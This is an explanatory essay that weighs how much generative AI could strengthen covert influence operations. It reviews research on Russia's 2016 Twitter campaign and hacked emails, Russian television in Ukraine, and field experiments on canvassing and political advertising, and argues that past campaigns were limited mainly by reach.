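# How much AI adds to influence operations, given how little past campaigns changed

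## What is an influence operation, and what would it mean for AI to strengthen one?

An influence operation is a coordinated and usually covert effort to shape what a target population believes, discusses or does. Governments aim them at foreign publics and at their own citizens, and politicians, hired firms and others run them too. Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, define them as "covert or deceptive efforts to influence the opinions of a target audience". Their definition covers any sender and both true and false messages. Changing opinions is only one of the aims they list. Some operations try to rouse people who already agree, and others try to draw attention away from an awkward story, which can work without anyone believing anything new.

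One well-documented influence operation is the Soviet campaign of the 1980s to blame AIDS on the United States. In July 1983 the Indian newspaper *Patriot*, a disinformation front for the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, published an anonymous letter from a supposed American scientist. The letter blamed AIDS on Pentagon weapons experiments at Fort Detrick, an army research site in Maryland. The Wilson Center's *Operation “Denver”* uses Bulgarian archives to trace what followed. In September 1985 the KGB asked Bulgarian state security to help spread the story abroad. The East German Stasi joined in, and in 1986 a brochure making the same case circulated at a summit of non-aligned countries in Harare. By 1987 the KGB was telling the Bulgarians that the work was going well, meaning that the story had spread widely in the mass media. That doesn't show how many readers believed it, or how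 many would have believed something similar anyway, since other theories blaming the US government for AIDS were already circulating in 1983. Researchers today have much the same problem with clicks and shares, which Goldstein and colleagues call inadequate stand-ins for influence.

Generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video on request, can now do much of the writing for an influence campaign and argue with people individually. How much this adds depends on what limited earlier operations.

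An influence operation differs from open campaigning mainly because it conceals who is behind it. A government that makes a speech and a candidate who buys a television advertisement also want to change minds, but the audience knows who is talking and can discount the message accordingly. Yadav, Riedl and colleagues, in *What Makes An Influence Operation Malign*, describe openness about origin as one test of whether a campaign is acceptable, and they place foreigners who pose as locals at the unacceptable end. American law similarly requires people who act for a foreign government in the United States to register, label their material and disclose the relationship, according to the Foreign Malign Influence Center's *FMI Primer* (2024). An advertisement can still be part of an influence operation if the buyer uses a false name. Covert activity can also be legal, and the European Union's diplomatic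 service, the EEAS (2026), describes foreign information manipulation as "mostly non-illegal".

An influence operation differs from hacking in that it targets people rather than machines. The National Intelligence Council's *Foreign Threats to the 2020 US Federal Elections* (2021) uses the term "election interference" only for action against the technical side of a vote, such as registration, counting or the reporting of results. Hackers can still supply stolen documents for a covert influence campaign to publish. A campaign can also spread claims about hacking when little hacking has taken place. The Council found that Iran and Russia spread false or inflated claims about compromised voting systems to weaken confidence in the 2020 election.

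### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion, in the strict sense, means offering someone reasons they can examine and reject, while manipulation means deceiving them or bypassing their judgement. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), a paper on testing AI models, bases the distinction on scrutiny, since rational persuasion succeeds only if the evidence holds up when the person examines it. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) counts an AI output as manipulative if it exploits cognitive biases or misrepresents information in ways likely to impair someone's decision-making.

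Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) groups the main proposals by whether they define it as bypassing reason, trickery or pressure, and gives counterexamples to each. Nagging and guilt trips would not count if manipulation had to be hidden, since the target can hardly fail to notice them. A definition that covers any appeal to something other than reason would include graphic warnings about smoking, which do not seem manipulative.

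A fake local news site run by an influence operation may publish accurate articles with sound arguments. Readers can check every reason it gives, but not who is paying for the site or why. On some philosophical accounts, that hidden intention is enough to make this manipulation, however good the arguments. Experiments seldom show whether people were manipulated, because they measure how far people's answers moved and not whether the influence was fair. Researchers tend to call any such shift a persuasive effect.

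### The steps an operation must pass

Several steps lie between a message and a political result. Somebody has to produce the content, and it has to reach people in the target population. They have to read or watch enough of it to understand it, and it has to change what they think or feel. That change has to last until it matters, and enough people have to act on it to change an outcome. In the AIDS campaign, the letter was the content, and it reached people through the newspaper and the Harare brochure. The Stasi's stated aims were at the end of this sequence: stronger anti-American feeling around the world and political controversy inside the United States.

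Goldstein and colleagues divide the chain differently, into four stages, because they were looking for places to intervene. In the first three, somebody builds a language model (an AI system that generates text), a propagandist gets access to it, and the propagandist distributes what it writes. In the fourth, the text affects what people believe.

The core of the chain comes from the political scientist John Zaller, whose 1992 book *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* treats opinion change as two steps. A person must first receive a message, which means coming across it and understanding it, and only then can they accept it. In *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out* (2012), Zaller withdrew much of the book's wider picture of politics but still thought the two-step account was sound.

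According to *The RAS Model*, a test of the theory on a Canadian election, whether people receive a message depends first of all on their political awareness, so those who follow politics closely get most messages and inattentive people get few. Whether they accept it depends on what they already think. People resist arguments that clash with their leanings, but only, according to the teaching summary *John Zaller's RAS Model*, if they know enough to notice the clash.

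These rules have opposite effects on how many people a message persuades. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a covert message attacks a party and the audience is that party's own supporters. Among the most attentive, 80% receive the message and 2% of those accept it, so 1.6% of the group change their view. In the middle group, 40% receive it and 10% of those accept it, so 4% change their view. Among the least attentive, 5% receive it and 20% of those accept it, so 1% change their view. A better-written message would persuade few more of the least attentive group as long as so few of them see it.

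Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, make a similar criticism of research on AI. Nearly all of it starts at the acceptance stage, with participants who have already agreed to pay attention. It also usually leaves out rival messages, although Zaller (1991), in *Information, Values, and Opinion*, had already extended the model to citizens who hear two opposing streams of communication at once.

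Zaller's work also gives reasons to treat durability and behaviour as separate steps. In the third part of his model, people answer survey questions from whatever considerations come most readily to mind, and recent ones come most readily. An answer given a minute after a conversation will therefore lean on that conversation. Zaller later worried that people may repeat their leaders' positions to an interviewer but give those positions little weight when they vote.

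### The arithmetic

Multiplying the steps gives a rough count of the people an operation changes:

*people changed = target population × share reached × share who take the message in × effect on those who do × share of the effect that lasts*

In this hypothetical example, the target population is 10 million, a fifth of the people reached take the message in, and 40% of the effect lasts. All the figures in the table are invented.

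| Case | Reached | Take it in | Changed at first | Still changed later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach 10%, effect 5 percentage points | 1,000,000 | 200,000 | 10,000 | 4,000 |
| Reach 0.1%, effect 5 points | 10,000 | 2,000 | 100 | 40 |
| Reach 0.1%, effect 50 points | 10,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 400 |
| Reach 0.1%, effect 5 points, a hundred times as many posts to the same readers | 10,000 | 2,000 | 100 | 40 |

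A message ten times as persuasive changes ten times as many people. But with reach at 0.1%, the gain is 360 people out of 10 million, and the operation still changes a tenth as many people as the plain message did with wide reach. The formula has no term for the volume of content. A hundred times as many posts, as in the last row, matter only if they raise one of the terms, for instance by reaching new readers or by fitting the message more closely to each one, and they have no effect if the accounts have no followers.

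The terms also differ in how much they can grow. No share can exceed one, so a campaign that already reaches half its target can at most double its reach, while one that reaches one person in a thousand could increase it up to a thousandfold. The essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that most of the variation is in exposure, since widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, and messages rarely differ that much in how persuasive they are.

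The formula is crude in ways that matter. It treats the steps as independent, but Zaller's model implies that they are not, since the people a message reaches may be the ones least open to it. The effect used has to be the one on people who take the message in, and they may be quite unlike the volunteers in an experiment. The formula also estimates only changes in opinion. To estimate the effect on an election, one has to multiply again by the share of people whose votes change as a result, then compare that number with the winning margin. The formula does not cover operations that work by distraction.

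### Marginal uplift

The marginal uplift from AI is the difference between what an operation achieves with AI and what the same actor would have achieved without it. The idea is familiar from research on weapons risks. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that an uplift study compares people who have an AI system with people who have, for example, only the internet.

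AI's uplift is the difference between what a campaign achieves with AI and what the same group would have achieved without it. If a well-staffed agency would have influenced 4,000 people with human writers and influences 4,400 with AI, the uplift is 400 people, even if AI wrote every word. For a small group that could not have run a campaign at all without AI, the whole result counts as uplift, though it may be tiny. A count of operations that used AI therefore measures adoption but provides little evidence of uplift.

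Saving money can also strengthen an operation, but only through what the operator does with the savings. If writing takes up a tenth of an operation's budget and AI halves that cost, 5% of the budget is freed for other things. Bengio and colleagues note that getting content in front of people often costs more than generating it, which limits how much the savings from cheaper writing can buy.

### Units of effect

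Studies report effects in several units, so the same number can mean different things in different studies. The simplest unit is the percentage-point effect on a yes-or-no item. If 40% of an untreated group support a policy and 45% of a treated group do, the effect is 5 percentage points. This is a net figure, so it could mean that eight people in a hundred moved towards the policy and three moved away. Percentage points are also the unit the formula requires, because they count people.

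Other experimenters ask for a position on a scale from 0 to 100 and compare averages. An average shift of 5 points could mean that everyone moved by 5 or that one person in ten moved by 50. It also doesn't show how many people changed sides, because an opponent who moves from 48 to 53 becomes a supporter, while one who moves from 20 to 25 is still an opponent. To address this, Chen and colleagues scored their five-point agreement questions both as an average and as a yes-or-no measure that counts any support.

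To pool studies that use different scales, researchers express effects in standard deviations (SDs), dividing the shift in answers by their ordinary spread. But the result then depends on how much people disagreed to begin with. A 5-point shift is 0.2 SD on an issue where answers have an SD of 25 points, and 0.5 SD on one where the SD is 10.

An intent-to-treat effect, which can come in any of these units, is the average effect on everyone whom researchers assigned to a message, including those who never received it. If they email 1,000 people, and the 100 who open the email move by 10 points while the rest do not move, the intent-to-treat effect is 1 point. In a survey experiment, where recruited participants see the message as part of the questionnaire, the intent-to-treat effect is close to the effect on those who took the message in. In a field experiment, where people go about their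 lives and can ignore the message, the effect on those who took it in can be ten or more times larger than the intent-to-treat effect. An intent-to-treat figure already includes the share who took the message in, so putting it into the formula and multiplying by that share again counts the same loss twice.

### Weak campaigns, strong conversations

The best measurements of past campaigns, including the Russian one around the 2016 American election, find little or no change in attitudes or votes. Yet in experiments where people talk with an AI system, their stated views often shift by a sizeable amount. Chen and colleagues tested chatbots against real campaign advertisements and found the two about equally persuasive once people were exposed to them. The weak effects of campaigns and the large shifts in experiments can both be real, because the studies measure different things. A study of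 a real campaign measures roughly the combined effect of reach, attention and persuasiveness, while an experiment with paid participants measures the effect on people who take a message in, after the researchers have taken care of reach and attention. A much more persuasive system would therefore change a great deal if past campaigns failed mainly because their messages were weak, but much less if they failed because hardly anyone who might have changed their mind was reading.

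## Did past state campaigns change attitudes or votes?

Much of the careful measurement concerns Russia's campaign around the 2016 American election. The Internet Research Agency (IRA), an organisation in St Petersburg with ties to the Kremlin, ran social media accounts on which its staff posed as ordinary Americans. Facebook estimated that 126 million of its users could have seen IRA content over two years. That estimate doesn't show how many of them noticed the posts or changed their minds. To find that out, researchers need to know which posts appeared in particular people's feeds and what those people thought before and afterwards.

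### What American Twitter users saw in 2016

In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency Foreign Influence Campaign on Twitter*, Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) combined survey answers with data on what respondents could have seen on Twitter. The polling firm YouGov surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users in three waves, the first in April 2016 and the last at the end of October, and asked them after the election how they had voted. The respondents also shared their account names, so the researchers could collect the 1.2 billion posts made by the accounts they followed in the eight months before the election and identify those from accounts Twitter had since linked to foreign governments.

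About 63% of users had at least one IRA post in their feed, which would be some 32 million Americans, but most of them had very few. In the last month of the campaign, the median respondent received none in any given week. One per cent of respondents (15 people) accounted for 70% of all exposures, and 10% accounted for 98%. Exposure to ordinary political content was much less concentrated. The top 1% accounted for 24% of exposures to news organisations' posts and 37% of exposures to politicians' posts.

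The people who received the most Russian posts were also unpromising targets. Strong Republicans had about nine times as many of the posts in their feeds as Democrats or Independents did, and most strong Republicans presumably already planned to vote for Donald Trump. Few recipients followed a Russian account. Most of the posts reached them through retweets by ordinary accounts they followed.

In the last month, respondents' feeds contained on average about 4 IRA posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from American politicians. IRA posts were therefore about 3% of that political content, and a handful of heavily exposed people accounted for most of the IRA average.

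Eady and colleagues then looked for changes in opinion. In April and October, respondents placed themselves on eight issues, such as a wall on the Mexican border, using scales from 0 to 100, and said where they thought Trump and Hillary Clinton stood. The researchers checked whether people with more Russian posts in their feeds changed their answers more between the two surveys. Comparing people with their own earlier answers removes the effect of fixed differences between them, such as upbringing or long-standing party loyalty. The researchers found no meaningful relationship between exposure to the posts and changes in people's own positions or in how far apart they thought the candidates were. Two of the estimates were statistically significant, about as many as chance would produce, and neither showed greater polarisation.

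The results for voting were similar. The researchers compared each person's preference in April with their reported vote, with their preference just before the election, and with a broader measure that also counted people who abandoned their candidate for a third party or stayed at home. All three estimates were close to zero and leaned slightly against Trump.

### How large an effect could the study have missed?

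Failing to detect an effect is weak evidence that there was none, since a small study can miss a large effect. Eady and colleagues therefore also ran equivalence tests, which check whether the data are inconsistent with an effect above a chosen size. For attitudes, they could reject effects larger than 0.2 SD on all but one of 18 outcomes. On an issue where answers have an SD of 25 points, the tests could have missed a shift of 3 or 4 points. Their estimates were much smaller than the 0.2 SD threshold, at around 0.05 SD, but a field experiment they cite found that televised issue advertisements had an effect of only about 0.01 SD. The attitude results therefore rule out a dramatic change in opinion, but they can't distinguish a campaign that had no effect from one that had several times the effect of a typical issue advertisement.

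The estimate for voting is more precise. The researchers used a statistical model to estimate how exposure to Russian posts changed Trump's vote, compared with nobody seeing any. Their best estimate was that exposure lowered his vote by 0.18 percentage points, with a 90% interval from a loss of 1.15 points to a gain of 0.78. Trump won Wisconsin by 0.77 points, and the researchers concluded that an effect that large was unlikely.

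That comparison needs two adjustments. First, a voter who switches from Clinton to Trump changes the margin by two votes, so a gain of 0.78 points for Trump could move the margin by as much as 1.56 points. Second, the estimate applies only to Twitter users, who were about 21% of American adults. If they voted at the same rate as everyone else and did not pass the effect on to other people, 1.56 points among them comes to about 0.33 points across the electorate. This is less than half the Wisconsin margin, and Clinton would also have needed Michigan and Pennsylvania to win. So if the model is right, the IRA's tweets very probably did not decide the election by persuading the people who read them.

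An effect within that limit could still be substantial. A gain of 0.78 points among 51 million Twitter users, with turnout of around 60%, would be about 240,000 votes nationwide. The average could also hide a large effect on a few people. A tenth of respondents had nearly all the exposure, so an average gain of 0.78 points could mean a gain of almost 8 points within that tenth and none elsewhere. There is no sign that this happened, and strong Republicans had little room to move towards Trump. But the study was not designed to measure how persuasive a post was to someone who read it with an open mind, and hardly anyone in the sample did so often enough for it to be measured.

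All of these limits also depend on the model, and the data are observational. People who follow accounts that retweet trolls differ from other people, and their views may have been changing for other reasons, which could hide a real effect as easily as create a false one. "Exposure" meant that a post would have appeared in someone's feed, whether or not they scrolled far enough to see it. Respondents reported their own votes. The data omit any IRA accounts that Twitter failed to identify and everything on Facebook and Instagram.

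### People who interacted with the trolls

People don't look at every post in their feeds, so it would help to study those who certainly did something with the posts. Bail, Guay and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency's impact on the political attitudes*, came closer to doing so. They surveyed 1,239 Republicans and Democrats who used Twitter at least three times a week in October and November 2017. Twitter then gave them the identities of 4,256 IRA accounts, including many that the public data disguised. Nearly a fifth of the respondents had interacted with one of these accounts at some point. Interactions included liking or retweeting an account's post, but also less direct contact, such as following an account or having a friend who mentioned one.

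The researchers mainly compared people who first interacted with a troll during the month between the surveys to people who never had. They found no detectable change in any of six outcomes. Four came from the surveys, which asked respondents to rate the other party, say how they would feel about having its members as relatives or colleagues, place themselves on an ideological scale and answer ten policy questions. The other two, taken from respondents' Twitter accounts, were the number of political accounts they followed and the share of those on their own side.

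Only 44 people were in the group that had newly interacted with a troll, against 1,106 in the comparison group. A simple comparison of groups this size has a margin of error of roughly ±0.3 SD, so it could have missed an effect larger than most political ads could be expected to have. Bail and colleagues partly made up for this by using YouGov's older records, from February 2016 to April 2018, which raised the number of exposed people to 213. They also checked separately for people with two or more interactions, and three or more. They still found no effect, but the only outcome available over that longer period was a five-point ideology question, and people seldom change their answer to it from one year to the next.

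The study also came at a poor time, because Twitter had suspended many of the accounts earlier in 2017, and the number active on a typical day had fallen from about 300 to 100. No election took place during the study, and it didn't measure voting or include anyone without a party. It does provide a second look at who encountered the trolls, using different people and a stricter definition of contact. The strongest predictor of interacting with a troll was already following mostly political accounts from one's own side, and the next was a strong interest in politics. Even for people who interacted with trolls, those interactions made up about 0.1% of their likes, mentions and retweets.

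### The stolen emails

Neither of these studies covers Russia's second operation in 2016. Russian military intelligence officers stole emails from the Democratic National Committee and from John Podesta, the chairman of Clinton's campaign, and gave them to WikiLeaks, which published them. In *How Russian Hackers and Trolls Exploited U.S. Media in 2016* (2019), Kathleen Hall Jamieson, a scholar of political communication, makes the fullest case that the leaks mattered. She argues that they worked mainly by changing what American journalists covered.

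Her best example is the afternoon of 7 October. At 3:00 the US government announced that Russia was behind the thefts, and that story led cable news for about half an hour. Shortly after 4:00 the *Washington Post* published a recording in which Trump boasted about groping women. At 4:32 WikiLeaks released the first of Podesta's emails. Coverage of what the emails said displaced coverage of who had stolen them, and gave editors something damaging about Clinton to run beside the recording. According to Jamieson's *The Effect of Russian Hacking (and Troll Reinforcement) on Press Coverage*, excerpts from Clinton's private speeches were again shaping the news two days later, on the day of the second presidential debate.

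The rest of Jamieson's argument relies on older research about the news. People tend to think the topics the news covers most are important, and undecided voters in particular weigh those topics when they choose. A candidate who receives more negative coverage than the opponent tends to lose support. Up to one in eight likely voters was still undecided as the election approached, and Clinton lost the election by about 78,000 votes across three states. The argument therefore requires only a small effect on undecided voters.

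The leak also didn't face the competition from news that held back the tweets. A troll's post had to compete with the 106 news posts a day in the average feed, but coverage of the leaked emails was among those posts, and Eady and colleagues would have counted it as domestic news. The audience also got it from reporters they already knew. Jamieson complained in the PBS interview *Why this author says it's highly probable Russian interference swung the 2016* that by crediting the emails to WikiLeaks, the press made people forget that Russia had supplied them.

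The argument is weakest at its last step, from coverage to votes, which nobody observed. In the research that Jamieson cites, the average correlation between an issue's prominence in the news and its importance to the public is 0.51, which is substantial but concerns what people consider important, not whom they vote for. It is also hard to know what the news would have covered without the leak. Clinton's emails were in the headlines for other reasons, above all when the FBI director, James Comey, told Congress on 28 October that the bureau had found more of them to examine. That was a separate matter involving her own server, but many voters could easily have confused the two. If so, the leak might have made the Comey story more damaging to her, or it might have made little difference because that story would have appeared anyway.

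A broader objection is that forecasts using only the economy and other conditions in place before the campaign came close to the actual result, which makes it hard to claim that Russia *must* have made the difference. According to the New York Journal of Books review of Jamieson's *Cyberwar*, Clinton finished within about a third of a percentage point of what those conditions predicted. This is only weak evidence that the campaign as a whole barely mattered, because such forecasts are not accurate to a third of a point and large effects can cancel out. For example, the recording may have taken two points from Trump and the emails may have restored them.

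Some evidence also suggests that the two Russian operations worked together. The Christian Science Monitor's *Study links Russian tweets to release of hacked emails* describes research by Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren of Clemson University, who found a burst of retweeting by trolls on 6 October, the day before the Podesta release. The users they retweeted gained 500,000 followers over the next four days, though the trolls probably didn't cause all of that growth, since other political accounts were probably gaining followers that week too. The timing is better evidence of coordination, because it suggests that someone at the IRA knew about the release in advance.

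A hack-and-leak operation depends on journalists treating the material as an ordinary story, which they can choose not to do. In 2020, Jamieson told journalists on a virtual reporting tour that the mainstream press and the platforms had "largely" learned this lesson, according to The Philippine Star's *Virtual report on US polls* (2020).

### Trolls, polls and betting odds

Other researchers have looked for the trolls' effect in national figures instead of following individuals. *Internet Research Agency Twitter activity predicted 2016 U.S. election polls* (Ruck, 2019) compared weekly retweets of IRA posts with the candidates' poll numbers, using vector autoregression, which predicts each series from its own past and the other's. Past retweets improved predictions of Trump's polls about a week later, but his past polls did not improve predictions of retweets, so changes in retweets came first.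 Every additional 25,000 retweets predicted a rise of about one percentage point in his polls, even after the researchers accounted for the popularity of his own tweets. Retweets did not predict Clinton's polls, although many of the posts attacked her. Ruck suggests that the trolls mostly reached conservatives who would never have voted for her.

Retweets can predict polls without influencing them. A party convention or a terrorist attack can excite Trump's supporters on Twitter within the hour but take a week to appear in the polls, because pollsters need time to interview people and publish. The paper acknowledges that it tested "prediction, not causality", in a passage that Reason's *No, Russian Bots Didn't Cause Trump's Poll Numbers To Increase 1 Percent* (2019) quotes. It also says that 25,000 retweets alone were unlikely to move 1% of the electorate.

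The Washington Post's *No, Russian Twitter trolls didn't demonstrably push Trump's poll numbers higher* (2019) raised more specific problems. Trump's highest poll figure in the data, about 44%, came in the week with the most retweets, just before or during the Republican convention. In the standard polling average, he never exceeded 38.3% in the two weeks around that date. The researchers had apparently averaged every available poll, including many from a series that consistently overstated his support. In a simple comparison, average retweets per post accounted for only about 27% of the variation in his polls. By the newspaper's rough count, 25,000 retweets were about 0.03% of election activity on Twitter. The most popular IRA post before the election, which was about a Black woman's pain and did not promote Trump, drew 97,498 retweets. At Ruck's rate of one point per 25,000 retweets, that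 post alone would have predicted a gain of nearly four points for Trump.

Another study uses Russian public holidays, such as Defender of the Fatherland Day, when trolls work less but nothing else should directly affect an American election. In *Reduced trolling on Russian holidays and daily US Presidential election odds*, Almond, Du and Vogel (2022) found that trolling fell by 35% on these holidays and that the Republicans did slightly worse in the betting markets. On PredictIt, a market open only to Americans, their implied chance of victory fell by about 1 percentage point. Extrapolating to no trolling at all gives a change of about 3 points. Unlike the Twitter studies, this design does not depend on who saw the trolls, so it doesn't matter that those people are unusual.

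The result is still hard to believe as a measure of persuasion. It comes from 15 holidays and measures what gamblers thought of Trump's chances, which is quite different from what voters thought of him. The dip occurred on the holiday itself, so for trolling to have caused it, the absence of a few hundred posts would have had to affect bettors, or the news they relied on, within hours. Ruck found a delay of a week, so the two results support each other less than they first appear to. Almond and colleagues also found no effect of the holidays on the mood of English-language tweets, the stock market or early odds for the 2020 election. The 2020 odds covered only eight holidays, long before the vote, so finding no effect there means little.

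### Russian television in Ukraine

State propaganda did change votes in Ukraine. *Electoral Effects of Biased Media* (Peisakhin and Rozenas, 2018) studies the presidential and parliamentary elections of 2014, the year Russia annexed Crimea. Only some Ukrainians could receive Russian analogue television with an ordinary aerial, depending on things like terrain and the distance to a transmitter. These have no obvious connection with politics, so two otherwise similar places might differ in whether they received the signal. The paper compares election results across such places, down to individual precincts, and also uses the researchers' own survey.

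"Electoral Effects of Biased Media: Russian Television in Ukraine" estimates that Russian television "substantially increased" average support for pro-Russian parties and candidates in Ukraine's 2014 elections. The evidence points to persuasion rather than higher turnout among existing supporters. The study compares places with and without the Russian signal, which is a much stronger design than comparing people who chose to watch with people who did not. It still assumes that these places would otherwise have voted alike. Areas near the Russian border had closer ties to Russia long before 2014, so the estimate depends on how well the researchers compared like with like.

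The effect varied widely and was largest among people who already sympathised with Russia. *When does Russian propaganda work*, an article for general readers by Peisakhin and Rozenas, reports that the broadcasts pushed people on both sides further towards the extremes, which implies that some opponents of Russia became more opposed. The average gain for pro-Russian parties is therefore the net result of shifts in both directions. In a country with fewer sympathisers, the same programmes might have achieved nothing or helped Russia's opponents.

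This agrees with Zaller's account, in which people may still reject a message that reaches them because of what they already think. It also makes the strong Republicans in the Twitter data seem a more promising audience. But they had less room to change their votes than the Ukrainian sympathisers did. A Ukrainian with mild pro-Russian feelings might have been planning to vote for a centrist party, while a strong Republican in October 2016 usually already intended to vote as the trolls wanted.

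The television campaign differed from the Twitter campaign in almost every other respect. Viewers knew the source and could watch it for hours every week, in a language that many of them spoke at home, during a war that gave them urgent reasons to want news. The source was undisguised and its bias was conspicuous, but the broadcasts still worked in Ukraine, at least on people inclined to agree. This counts against an argument that Peisakhin and Rozenas note from critics who doubt that biased media matter, which is that obvious bias makes a source ineffective or even causes a backlash. Hiding the source, which is most of the labour in a troll operation, may matter less than having an audience.

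### What follows from weak effects

The Twitter studies give much more direct evidence that the campaign reached too few persuadable people than that its messages were unconvincing. Researchers counted the campaign's posts in people's feeds and found few, mostly in the feeds of committed partisans. They had almost no chance to measure how the same posts would affect an undecided voter who read them every day, so the studies don't show that foreign propaganda is unpersuasive or that voters see through it.

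More propaganda would not necessarily have worked. The IRA would have needed about 25 times as many posts in the average feed to match the national news media. A modern operation could write that many cheaply with AI. But if the additional posts had spread as the originals did, 70% of them would have gone to the same 1% of users. The operation would have had to find new readers, and the Ukrainian case suggests that they would have had to be people who had some sympathy for the message but were not already fully persuaded.

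These measurements cover 2014 to April 2018, before generative AI was useful to propagandists. They provide a baseline for what one troll farm achieved on one platform and what television achieved in a country at war, but not an upper limit on what a different operation could do. They do put the burden of proof on anyone who infers influence from a large number of posts or views. The IRA, for example, had 32 million potential readers on Twitter, and the best estimate of its effect on Trump's vote among them is slightly below zero.

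## Why do political messages usually move so few people?

Legal election campaigns have much better access to voters than the Russian trolls did. An American presidential campaign has lists of registered voters with their addresses, money to buy ads in their feeds, and staff to knock on their doors. If its messages still persuade few people, poor reach can't be the only thing that limits covert campaigns. A covert operator can lie more freely or publish stolen documents, but rarely has better access to voters. The best-measured campaigns took place in 2020 or earlier and used messages written by people.

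### Canvassers, letters and phone calls

*The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combined 40 existing field experiments with nine new studies. In a typical experiment, a real campaign picks the voters it wants to persuade and contacts a random selection of them. Researchers then compare the votes or stated preferences of the voters who were contacted with those of the voters who were not.

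| Type of election and contact | Average effect (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| General election, contact in the last two months | 0.13 | −0.29 to 0.55 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured at once | 2.13 | −0.20 to 4.45 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured later | −0.59 | −2.52 to 1.35 |
| Ballot measures | 3.23 | 1.44 to 5.03 |
| Primaries | 4.51 | −1.40 to 10.42 |

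According to the first row, late contact in a general election persuades about one voter in 800, or one in 175 on the most optimistic reading. The figure for primaries is much higher but much less certain. Kalla and Broockman describe it as a clear effect, although its interval includes zero.

In the new experiments, a canvassing organisation called Working America first enrolled voters in an online survey on many subjects. Its canvassers then visited them with either a political message or a placebo. The researchers compared only people who had come to the door, so unanswered doors don't explain the result. In the last two months of the 2016 campaign, the estimated effect on support for the candidates was −0.005 standard deviations, or about a quarter of a percentage point in the wrong direction, with a margin of error of about 2 points. Across all the studies of personal contact late in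 a campaign, including earlier ones, the average effect was 0.58 points, and the confidence interval again included zero.

Lack of skill alone does not explain the canvassers' results. The same organisation raised support for its candidate by about 11 points in Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic primary for mayor, and its visits increased turnout in North Carolina by nearly 2 points in 2016.

### Advertisements

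A small average effect could conceal a few advertisements that work very well on certain people. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, looked for such advertisements during the 2016 presidential race. In each of 29 weeks, they recruited 1,000 or 2,000 Americans and showed them either current campaign advertisements or a placebo advertisement for car insurance. They ran 59 experiments on 49 advertisements, with 34,000 people. On average, an advertisement moved opinion of a candidate by 0.049 points on a five-point scale and vote choice by 0.7 percentage points, and the researchers could not distinguish the change in vote choice from zero. People answered straight after watching, so the effect had no time to fade.

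Attack advertisements worked about as well as positive ones, and Democrats, Republicans and independents responded by similar amounts. The researchers estimated that the true effects on vote choice varied between experiments with a standard deviation of about 2 points. They call this variation small, but if the effects follow a bell curve, roughly one advertisement in 40 would gain more than 4.7 points among people who had just seen it. The statistical tests also could not rule out that every advertisement had the same effect and the differences were due to chance.

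Coppock and colleagues also show how researchers could come to believe in a formula for persuasive messages. If journals had published only the experiments with statistically significant effects on favourability, readers would have seen one large success and three backfires, one of them large, and theorists could then have found something special about each.

One advertisement is very little exposure, though. *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* (Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues, 2023) tested a whole campaign. Acronym, a left-leaning American non-profit, spent $8.9 million on online advertising against Donald Trump and for Joe Biden during the eight months before the 2020 election. It targeted moderate voters in five battleground states who knew relatively little about politics. The study covered 2 million of them, including about 288,000 whom Acronym had randomly excluded from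 its advertising. Among the rest, those whom Facebook could identify were shown the advertisements an average of 754 times each.

Overall turnout changed by −0.06 percentage points, with an interval from −0.30 to 0.17. Turnout rose by 0.4 points among people who leaned towards Biden and fell by 0.3 points among those who leaned towards Trump. These are intent-to-treat effects, which average over everyone assigned to the treatment group, and Facebook could match only about 60% of that group to accounts. Among people who could receive the advertisements, the effects might therefore have been a rise of about 0.7 points and a fall of about 0.5. The researchers had no data on how people voted, so they could not tell whether the campaign changed any votes. They conclude that Russia's $150,000 of Facebook advertising in 2016, about a sixtieth of Acronym's budget, could not plausibly have shifted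 turnout enough to decide that election.

In *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026) worked with Meta to remove political advertisements from some users' feeds for the last six weeks of the 2020 campaign. The experiment included 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. Facebook users who kept their political advertisements saw an average of 23 a week. Removing the advertisements had no detectable effect on political knowledge, polarisation, turnout or opinion of the candidates, and the researchers could rule out effects on opinion of Trump larger than 0.024 standard deviations.

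The result for votes is less precise. Most people saw advertisements from their own party, and the best estimate is that these gained the party 2 net votes per 100 Facebook users, with an interval from −0.2 to 4.2, again counting a switch between the parties as two votes. That interval includes effects that a campaign would gladly pay for. The advertisements were also a poor test of persuasion, because only 26% of the presidential ones tried to persuade, while 46% asked for donations, and undecided voters saw fewer political advertisements than people who had already made up their minds. The Russian trolls' posts had also gone mostly to committed partisans, but in 2020 the campaigns may have chosen that audience deliberately, since it is supporters who donate.

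### Why one more message changes so little

**Limited attention.** People barely glance at much of what campaigns send them, but even the messages they notice tend to have small effects. Only 1% of impressions of Acronym's promoted news stories led to a click, and nearly half its videos failed to play for even two seconds while mostly in view. Canvassers in 2016 talked to voters face to face and still changed few votes. Over 90% of the people whom Coppock and colleagues assigned to watch campaign advertisements remembered seeing one, yet the effects were small. In Zaller's terms, these people received the message but did not accept it.

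**Party loyalty.** In a general election, most voters can decide based on a candidate's party alone. Kalla and Broockman point out that fewer Americans than before hold views that conflict with their party's, so learning about a candidate's policies usually gives them another reason to vote as they already intended. Voters can't rely on party labels in this way in primaries or on ballot measures. In North Carolina's nonpartisan state Supreme Court race in 2016, leaflets that canvassers left at the door raised support for their candidate by about 9 points. Similar leaflets about the partisan race for governor had an estimated effect of 3.5 points, which could have been due to chance. Both estimates are rough, and some people may have had the leaflet beside them when they answered the survey.

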